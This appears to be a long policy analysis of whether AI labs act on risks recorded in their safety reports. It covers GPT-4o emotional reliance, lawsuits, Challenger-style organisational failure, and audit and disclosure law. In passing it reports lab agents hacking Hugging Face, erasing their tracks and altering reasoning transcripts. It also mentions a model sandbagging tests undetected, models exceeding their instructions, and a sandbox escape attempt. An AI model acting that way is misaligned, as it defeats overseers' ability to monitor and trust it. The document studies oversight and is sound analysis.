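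Some people had become very attached to GPT-4o, as their reaction to losing it shows. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest under the hashtag #Keep4o, quotes a user who had named the chatbot Rui and felt that no other model could be him. Another user compared the switch to "meeting a new person". Protest posts can't show how common such feelings were, but these do show that withdrawing a model can hurt the people who rely on it most, which makes emotional reliance harder to fix than a security fault. Phang and colleagues' survey in November 2024 had already found some distress about changes to the model.

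Repeating the 2025 trial with a newer model, more heavy users and a group without a chatbot would give much better evidence of whether the concern has been resolved than another policy score. Updating the 0.15% estimate using the same method would also help, but OpenAI has warned that future measurements may not be comparable.

### What the lawsuits add

Lawsuits over ChatGPT have raised questions about how OpenAI decided to release GPT-4o, but so far they consist mainly of allegations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron quotes their claim that OpenAI put profit before child safety and failed to warn parents of known dangers.

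The complaint also alleges that OpenAI shortened GPT-4o's safety testing to launch sooner. According to the 2024 card, outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March until late June, so some testing started well before the May launch and some continued after it. METR and Apollo Research did their assessments after the text version was out. This timing fits the allegation, but it also fits an ordinary staged release in which voice came later. An internal schedule showing what OpenAI had planned to finish before May would help settle the question.

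Other allegations bear more directly on reliance. Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, an advocate's account of the complaint, says that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood Raine. His use allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to a few hundred in April, and OpenAI's monitoring allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If this is right, OpenAI had an internal record of a serious problem with one user. Raine died on 11 April, so the sycophantic update released two weeks later can't have contributed to his death.

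OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of service, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. According to Orlins, the company also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. OpenAI said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, but the full logs are sealed, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said Raine had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

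Seven more families sued in California that November, four over suicides and three over delusions. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these suits as coordinated, with large identical passages. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three further cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

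As of December 2026, there still doesn't seem to be a judgment on the testing claims in Raine or the state cases. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 4 December 2026) summarises the states' central allegation, which is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. The suits don't yet change any codes in the table.

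### From the first record to a routine test

| Date | Days since the card | Step | Code for the concern at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | 0 | OpenAI records signs of attachment and promises study | Deferred |
| 25 March 2025 | 229 | OpenAI and MIT report that heavy use goes with dependence | Deferred |
| 2 May 2025 | 267 | OpenAI says its reliance research isn't yet part of its release process | Deferred |
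| 3 October 2025 | 421 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model | Acted, by the lab's word only |
| 27 October 2025 | 445 | OpenAI publishes test results and makes the test standard | Acted and re-tested, for the model's replies |
| 6 August 2026 | 728 | OpenAI publishes its first reliance scores for users under 18 | Acted and re-tested, for the model's replies |

OpenAI announced a routine test for emotional reliance 445 days, or almost 15 months, after recording the concern. Counting from GPT-4o's launch would add about three months. Some of the delay was reasonable, because OpenAI had to find out who was at risk and then define a bad reply well enough to grade one. The 216 days between the trial paper and the routine test are harder to explain that way, since OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect signs of dependence in conversations.

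The top code applies only to the model's replies and is based on OpenAI's own figures. The original concern, that people might come to depend on the model, is still coded "acted, by the lab's word only".

The 2024 passage probably helped bring about the test. OpenAI says its definition of unhealthy reliance builds on its earlier research, which followed from the card. The April failure and the Raine lawsuit also added pressure, but the lawsuit can't have started the work, because OpenAI had said earlier that August, when it launched GPT-5, that it was developing better tests for emotional distress.

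## Why would a lab record a risk and not act on it?

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model overstepped its instructions more often than the previous one, but it announced no measure against this until after the attack on Hugging Face. Sociologists and accident investigators have long studied organisations that write down a danger and carry on regardless, and most of their explanations don't require anyone to have been cynical or to have lied. These explanations lead to different predictions, so an outsider can partly test them.

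### Paperwork for an audience

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations have many procedures that hardly affect daily work because outsiders expect to see them. An organisation that looks properly run attracts money and trust, but following every procedure would often get in the way of the work, so it keeps the procedures officially while its staff work differently. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Their examples include schools, which count students carefully but pay less attention to how much they learn, and hospitals, which document treatments more carefully than cures.

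Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), after the methods of financial auditing had spread through British hospitals, universities and other public services. Power argued that auditors often checked whether an organisation had a system of controls, because that was easier than judging the work itself. Checking can become a ritual that reassures people but gives them little information. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from older disasters to AI and cites Power on the danger of treating risk management as an end in itself. It counts much of the auditing and documentation of AI models among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals".

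Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out what they had to do to comply. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which sometimes changed how they treated people and sometimes mainly signalled good faith. Edelman and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking how well they worked. California's law on AI frameworks carries a similar risk of symbolic compliance, since each lab writes the framework it has to follow and a court could treat a detailed framework as proof of care.

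Safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI isn't all for show. If safety reports were mainly for display, labs would document whatever outsiders asked about and make much the same internal decisions with or without the report. But Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model widely, when no outsider was asking for one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, without publishing a card. Decoupling may still explain why a lab didn't act on a particular concern.

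### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known about problems with the O-rings for years.

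After a shuttle flight in April 1985, engineers found that the main O-ring in one booster joint had failed to seal and that the backup ring had eroded. That July, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, imposed a launch constraint, a formal rule that the shuttle could not fly until someone had resolved the problem or justified flying with it. The booster project manager then waived the constraint before every flight, including the six before Challenger's last.

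According to the commission, the senior officials responsible for the final launch didn't know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six earlier waivers. Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall had mistakenly marked the problem closed in the tracking system. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. Thiokol's managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice, and the senior officials didn't know about the dispute either.

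NASA had therefore documented the concern, attached a rule to it and recorded a decision each time it waived the rule. Someone coding those records by the method described earlier might have entered "accepted with reasons" six times. The code would have been accurate but would not have shown that acceptance had become routine.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had gradually come to see O-ring damage as normal, not that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. When the O-rings eroded unexpectedly, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that there was still a margin of safety. Every safe return then seemed to confirm this. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

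She also described structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from seeing the whole problem. Each specialist knows only part of it, and reports lose detail on the way to management. A serious risk can therefore be on record in several places without anyone in charge understanding it, even if nobody hides anything.

Vaughan's account predicts that leaders of AI labs will lack facts their own specialists have, and that labs will come to accept results that would once have worried them. Both predictions have some support. OpenAI warned in its June card of both better hacking and more overstepping, yet didn't monitor all its own hacking tests. In September it compared GPT-6 Astra with Sol, which had been worse than its predecessor. A lab that judges each model only against the one before can let its standard slip without anyone deciding to lower it.

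Structural secrecy can't explain a warning that reached the people in charge. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (New York Times, 2026) that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests. They were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, say that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The reporters saw the messages, so the evidence is better than rumour, but the full exchange isn't public.

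If that account is right, the simplest explanation is the release schedule. Kroll and colleagues cite Boeing as an earlier example of business pressure. Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem on the 737 MAX 8, and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the subsystem worked differently in the new plane, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about important differences. A series of fatal accidents followed. If schedule pressure is the reason, we would expect labs to fix what they can fix quickly and put off whatever would delay a launch.

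### What David Robinson said when he left OpenAI

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. thezvi identifies him as the lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra card. On 3 October 2026, he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", announcing that he had resigned that week after three and a half years. He criticised the way the company worked but not the accuracy of the reports.

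Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He called this trial and error and argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these grow more serious as the models become more capable. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary.

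Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from industries where mistakes kill people. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. In an NPR interview (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026), he gave the example of a tired airport mechanic who ticks the wrong box. Aviation has enough backup checks that this needn't cause a disaster, but he said AI companies don't yet have anything comparable.

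He also wanted new research into making models behave safely when nobody is watching. In a separate interview with Ezra Klein, he said the problem with getting models to do what people intend, known as alignment, was that "we don't know how". This suggests another reason for inaction, which is that a lab may try to fix a problem it has recorded and fail because nobody has a reliable fix. In that case, the same concern should keep coming back despite serious attempts to fix it, as overstepping has.

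In the same interview, Robinson said that OpenAI kept publishing warnings but ultimately went on training and deploying the dangerous models it was warning about, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). The earlier cases show that OpenAI acted on some of its warnings, but Robinson's point was that it usually didn't treat a warning as a reason to stop.

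Robinson's account fits Vaughan's explanation better than Meyer and Rowan's. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. The Israeli newspaper Globes (2026) reports that he also mentioned Anthropic's admission that a wrong setting had disabled some of its protections. He attributed such incidents to a fast, flexible way of working, not necessarily to exceptional failures by one company.

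He also blamed a safety approach that, in words quoted by Mint, begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up. People who think that way may sincerely record a risk but put off acting on it because they assume someone will deal with it later. That would leave a lot of work undone, such as the tests of long-range autonomy that OpenAI still lacked when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

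Someone still has to go back to those concerns, and Robinson's reason for leaving suggests why that might not happen. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, citing Business Insider, reports that he considered staying to push for changes in staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues were always busy with their current project, and he decided that companies also needed outside pressure. If the people who document one model's problems have to start on the next launch immediately, old concerns could easily be forgotten.

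The essay gives one person's view and doesn't show how many documented concerns OpenAI left unresolved. Robinson had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he says the decision to speak out was entirely his own.

OpenAI responded that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It paused training several times in 2026 and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which is good evidence for the second claim. But in July it took a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it can safely manage its models.

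Releasing models first and fixing them later seems to have caused trouble before there were capable agents, though Robinson told NPR that this approach, iterative deployment, had worked well for chatbots and that far more capable agents had made it inadequate. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, had made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his view that safety had lost out to products. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 was also a chatbot failure. Robinson may still be right that the stakes have risen.

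### The argument over iterative deployment

Former and current OpenAI staff argued about Robinson's essay online, and thezvi quotes the exchange. Miles Brundage, who according to Gizmodo led OpenAI's preparations for artificial general intelligence until October 2024, agreed with Robinson. He regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment, which he thought might have made sense briefly in the days of GPT-3.

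An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told Brundage not to regret it and called iterative deployment a massive success. roon argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage answered that people use the term for very different things. He did not object to getting some real-world experience, but thought the term had also given companies "license to sloppiness".

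Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he resigned earlier in 2026, largely sided with Robinson. He agreed that AI companies hadn't adopted enough of the professional safety engineering used in other fields. He thought practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

roon has a point, because some problems only appear when large numbers of people use a product. But the argument works only if the failures are small enough to learn from. Robinson's best-known line, that the time for trial and error is over, depends on the same question. In the essay it begins with "If this is the situation", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes it. Globes explains that the situation he had in mind was one where rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. Someone who thinks failures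 will remain recoverable could accept his reasoning and still defend iterative deployment.

Brundage said companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but that releasing a product with known flaws speeds up the release but not the learning. A lab already knows about a concern it has documented, so it can't justify the release by saying it needed to discover the problem.

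A lab may still need to find out how common or harmful a known problem is. In 2024 OpenAI had only a few testers' remarks to suggest that people might become emotionally reliant on GPT-4o. It later learned much more from millions of real conversations, which it couldn't have had without releasing the model. That is a reasonable defence of the release, provided the lab collects and uses the evidence. The defence is much weaker for a jailbreak that testers have already shown to work.

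A lab may have other good reasons to release a model with a known flaw. Fixing one problem can create another, and a safeguard that stops an attacker may also block legitimate work. A lab that has weighed this properly should have written down its reason at the time of the decision, ideally with the circumstances in which it would reconsider. For example, OpenAI's reason for accepting GPT-5.2-Codex's weaker resistance to jailbreaks would no longer hold if people began using the model for general conversation.

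Publishing a flaw can also help people protect themselves. OpenAI's June card advised users to supervise Sol on long tasks, and a careful customer could do that. But the advice couldn't help Hugging Face, which wasn't supervising the agents that attacked it. A warning to customers does little for other people, so a lab has less excuse for leaving a risk in place when outsiders would bear it.

### Does criticism make labs less candid?

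Labs and their defenders can also argue that critics are punishing the wrong companies, because labs get bad press for reporting an embarrassing result but not for skipping the test. If that continues, the argument goes, labs will learn to reveal less in their safety reports.

A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose that admitting a flaw costs a lab $c$ in bad publicity. If the lab keeps quiet, there is a probability $p$ that someone else will reveal the flaw, and the lab then pays a larger cost $k$ for having hidden it. A lab that cares only about its reputation will admit the flaw when

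$$c < pk$$

If getting caught hurts the lab four times as much as owning up, the lab should admit anything that has more than a 25% chance of coming out. Criticism of candid cards raises $c$, the harm from owning up, and makes silence more attractive. Criticism of missing or evasive cards raises $k$, the harm from getting caught, and makes silence less attractive, as do independent testers, who raise $p$, the chance of getting caught. The argument about candour therefore holds only for criticism of candid cards.

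There is no obvious sign so far that labs have become less candid under scrutiny. In February 2026 the Midas Project used OpenAI's own system card to accuse it of breaking its safety framework. OpenAI still included Sol's overstepping in the first of its five main points in June, and in September it reported that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Anthropic had also faced plenty of scrutiny by then, and according to Asianet Newsable it disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 had tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs.

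This is a weak test because other things also changed. California's law took effect in January, and the labs had more incidents to report. They may also have known about problems they didn't report. Criticism might affect where a lab puts bad news, such as the UK institute's findings on Astra, which OpenAI left out of its launch announcement.

A better test would use measurements that a lab has published for several models in a row. Some will have attracted bad press and others gone unnoticed. If criticism makes labs less candid, we would expect them to drop the criticised measurements, or report them more vaguely, more often than the others. A researcher could make this comparison using public cards, but would need to allow for tests that the lab had retired because they had become too easy.

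Candour inside a company is harder to observe. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events. But if employees took the dismissals as a warning against speaking up, some concerns might never be recorded in a safety report.

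### Which explanation fits best?

| Explanation | What an outsider should see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Reports follow outside demand and have little effect on decisions | Doesn't fit Anthropic's early review of Mythos Preview |
| Divided knowledge and drift | Leaders lack facts that specialists have, and standards slip from model to model | Fits the June card, but not the emails to executives |
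| Schedule pressure | Labs put off fixes that would delay a launch | Fits the emails, but not the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Reasoned acceptance | A written reason, and a condition for reconsidering it | Fits GPT-5.2-Codex's jailbreak result |
| No known fix | The same concern returns after serious attempts to solve it | Fits overstepping, which fell in coding work but not in hacking tests |

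More than one of these explanations can apply to the same concern. For the unmonitored tests at OpenAI, schedule pressure has the most direct evidence, because executives reportedly gave the schedule as their reason. Divided knowledge probably contributed, since nobody seems to have connected the findings on hacking with those on overstepping. Neither explains why Astra still attacked targets outside its task after OpenAI had tightened its controls. The lack of a reliable fix seems more important in that case.

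The best statistical evidence for the display explanation is the finding that labs announce weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones. Zhu argues that decoupling predicts this pattern and structural secrecy doesn't. If whoever wrote the changelog just missed some changes, they shouldn't have missed weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones.

Zhu gives an example of how this can look to a reader. Google DeepMind had tied a threshold to AI substantially speeding up research and development, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It later replaced the figure with a reference to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

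However, the pattern is less clear once new commitments are included. These are also good news for a lab, yet 62% of them were unannounced or only partly announced. If we count them with the strengthenings, the share for all good news is 60% (122 of 205), and the gap between good and bad news shrinks from 18 percentage points to 10.

Structural secrecy might also explain more of the gap than Zhu allows. When a lab strengthens a commitment, it often adds something with a name, such as a new report or committee, which is easy to remember when writing a summary. It can weaken a commitment by cutting a clause or changing "will" to "may", which someone summarising the revision by theme could easily overlook. Zhu makes a similar point about motive, suggesting that changelog writers may simply be keen on the new measures.

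So the finding can't show that anyone meant to hide a weakened promise. It also concerns only the wording of frameworks, and a lab could describe its revisions badly while fixing every problem listed in its system cards, or the reverse. Earlier drafts of the changelogs would be much better evidence of intent, but labs don't publish them. If a draft had listed a weakened commitment and an editor had taken it out, the omission would be hard to explain as a mistake.

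## Who can check the records that labs keep inside?

Changelog drafts are one kind of internal record that could show what a lab knew and decided. Five other kinds would probably settle most of the cases left open so far.

| Internal record | What it contains | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Known risks, with an owner and a status for each | Had anyone at OpenAI connected Sol's better hacking with its overstepping before July 2026? |
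| Test logs | Raw results, settings and grades | How often did CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent work after the repair? |
| Minutes of release decisions | Who advised what, and why | Did OpenAI set the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed before the tests or after them? |
| Waivers | Decisions to go ahead without a normal safeguard | Did anyone approve running hacking tests without monitoring? |
| Repair tickets | Who fixed a fault, and when | How many of the 16 biosafety submissions did OpenAI patch? |

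Labs may use other names for these records, and may not keep all of them. A missing record can also be informative. If OpenAI ran its hacking tests without monitoring and there is no waiver, perhaps nobody decided to accept that risk.

A regulator may be able to read a lab's internal records but not publish them, and an auditor may publish a finding but have no power to make the lab act on it.

### What California requires

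The main US law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model or substantially change an old one.

SB 53 mostly requires labs to disclose the concerns they document. A lab has to act on a concern only if its own framework requires it, and the state sets no minimum for what the framework promises. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who said the law basically requires a company to choose its own safety plan and be honest about it. The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.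 It doesn't cover emotional reliance on a chatbot, even if many users are harmed separately.

California gets some information about what happens before a release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office receives only this summary, not the test logs or minutes behind it. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. According to a legislative committee analysis, legislators removed an earlier requirement to make these assessments public.

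The ban on false statements may matter more for follow-through. Developers can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers can't make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. If a lab claimed to have fixed a catastrophic fault and its repair tickets showed otherwise, California could sue even if nobody had been hurt. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a lab that sincerely misjudged whether a fix had worked would probably not be liable.

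Only the Attorney General can sue for these violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but bad publicity is probably a bigger risk for the largest labs.

Another gap is in incident reporting. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the threshold. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

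That part could arguably fit, because the agents had tried to cover their tracks and modify the transcripts of their reasoning, according to Sam Manning, a GovAI researcher quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). But the deception has to happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and lawyers could disagree about whether a hacking test counts as one. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

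### Europe, New York and Illinois

| Law | Main duty | Must the lab act on a documented concern? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Only if its own framework requires it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report to the Commission | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report incidents | Mostly disclosure |
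| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Have an annual audit | An audit can reveal inaction but doesn't itself correct it |

The European Union asks the most of AI labs. Its AI Act requires companies offering the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market or society. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to comply. A lab that signs the code must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, the lab must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. The lab must also send the European Commission a report on the model.

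Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a lab to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle, it could obtain all five kinds of record. It is less clear whether these powers apply to a model that a lab never puts on the European market, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

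New York's law resembles California's SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's annual audits would give an outsider a regular reason to look at a lab's records, which SB 53 doesn't do. SB 53 requires a lab to describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved, but a lab could comply by disclosing that it used none.

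State laws may also not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### What auditors would need to see

How much an audit can reveal depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage, sets out four levels of assurance. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

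| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, and some internal information about it | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, decision records, past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and sustained concealment |
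| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, any process or decision, and relevant internal messages | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs and hardware checks, with unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and describes it as achievable immediately. It recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and projects that it will be ready by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 still needed research at the time of the proposal, and level 4 is meant to be strong enough to verify compliance with an international treaty.

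Level 2 is the first level at which an auditor could do much to check whether a lab followed through, because an auditor at level 1 relies heavily on what the company says. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the lab's tests, reads release checklists and decision records, and asks staff whether they follow the written procedure. The records could include minutes, waivers and repair tickets, but only for the cases the auditor samples.

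The proposal warns against judging a company by its best-known product, a mistake it calls portfolio blindness. For example, a level 1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol in June might have confirmed everything in the system card and still missed the danger of the July attack, because OpenAI wasn't monitoring all its tests and one of the models involved was unreleased. Alan Chan of GovAI, also quoted by Gioino, says labs' published tests may not represent how they used the models internally, where some safeguards were off.

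A level 2 auditor would have had a better chance of finding the gap in monitoring through interviews or incident records. But the auditor would have needed to ask about tests as well as products, because a general audit of safeguards could easily have focused on customers, as OpenAI's own card did.

Audits may also hide some of the history that an outsider wants to trace. Under the proposal, auditors would work closely with companies and give them a chance to fix problems before publishing the results. This is good for safety because labs fix problems sooner. But if the published report describes only the repaired system, readers won't learn that there was a concern or how long the lab had known about it.

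### Can auditors be independent, discreet and numerous enough?

A lab that pays its auditor can hire a more agreeable one next time. The proposal would limit this with standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors. It would also create a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of US listed companies. But it requires funding from someone other than the lab only from level 3 upwards, so a lab could still pay its auditor at the level the proposal recommends for leading companies now.

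Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from more auditing. Their arguments may still be right, but this possible conflict of interest is a reason to set up the overseeing body early. California has begun to legislate on AI auditors, with AB 1405 on enrolling them and SB 813 on independent organisations that verify AI systems. Such rules can make auditors more trustworthy, but auditors will see a lab's files only if something else leads to an audit.

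Labs also object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or details of unrepaired security flaws. xAI sued over a different California law, which requires companies to publish information about their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The need for secrecy is a much stronger argument against publication than against a confidential audit. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers, and the proposal suggests similar arrangements, such as letting a few auditors read sensitive files on the lab's premises. The board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and everyone else a summary.

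Some of the technology for these checks is immature. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware that protected both the model and the tests, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Reviewers don't need this technology to read minutes or repair tickets on site, so its immaturity is a poor reason to withhold those records.

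SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later. Under the proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would discourage labs from using secrecy as an excuse.

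The shortage of experts is harder to solve. An auditor may need to understand machine learning, cybersecurity, biology and corporate governance, and people who do can often earn more at a lab. The proposed solutions include teams drawn from several organisations, accreditation and automation. But Chan told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". Without such tools, one person reading the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face case at one a minute would need about 29 working weeks.

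Whether a lab acted on a concern it documented may be one of the easier things to audit. Auditors routinely check that a problem was assigned to someone, that a decision was made and that the fix was completed, and an experienced accountant could do much of this work. Specialists could then focus on judging whether the fix reduced the risk.

### What labs have agreed to show outsiders

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House that commits them to "robust internal controls" and provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company that kept its auditor away from its release decisions would face criticism but no penalty.

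Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Ordinary testers usually get a model for a few days or weeks, but embedded evaluators could see decisions as a lab makes them. They might therefore notice a concern that never reached a system card because the lab dropped the model.

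The clearest step so far is OpenAI's November agreement to show Apollo Research its intervention records, which are close to the repair records an outsider would want. Its value to outsiders depends largely on whether Apollo can publish its findings without OpenAI's approval. SaferAI found in 2025 that no lab's framework guaranteed this to outside evaluators.

METR and Redwood Research had access to the agents' messages and reasoning, so their reports on the Hugging Face attack gave the public far more detail than a system card would. But they investigated after the harm was done. An embedded evaluator would be more useful if it could see a waiver while there was still time to object.

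### What employees can reveal

Some employees already have access to the records that auditors are asking for. Two OpenAI employees told reporters that executives had put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring, a decision that no public document mentioned. SB 53 protects some disclosures by employees, but not disclosures to the press, so it wouldn't have protected theirs.

The law gives special protection to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. A large lab breaks SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework, so an employee who discovers that colleagues skipped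 a safeguard it requires can report this without showing that anyone was in danger.

Other staff have weaker protection. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although contractors may well do some of a lab's testing. An engineer with no safety duties who finds a false entry in a test log must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. Neither law is much help to someone worried about a risk that is serious but legal, too small to count as catastrophic, and missing from the lab's framework.

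A protected employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report was probably a contributing factor. The lab then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The court can also award legal fees and order the lab to stop retaliating.

SB 53 also makes each large lab set up an anonymous channel for these concerns. Every month, the lab must tell the person who raised a concern how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the concerns and its responses with its directors and officers, except anyone accused of wrongdoing. These updates create something very close to a record of follow-through, with the concern, a series of dates and the action taken.

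But the public won't see the reports that employees make to the state under these rules, because they are exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General's annual summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. Readers may learn how many employees raised concerns, but not which lab they worked for or whether it fixed anything.

### What investigations and lawsuits have brought out

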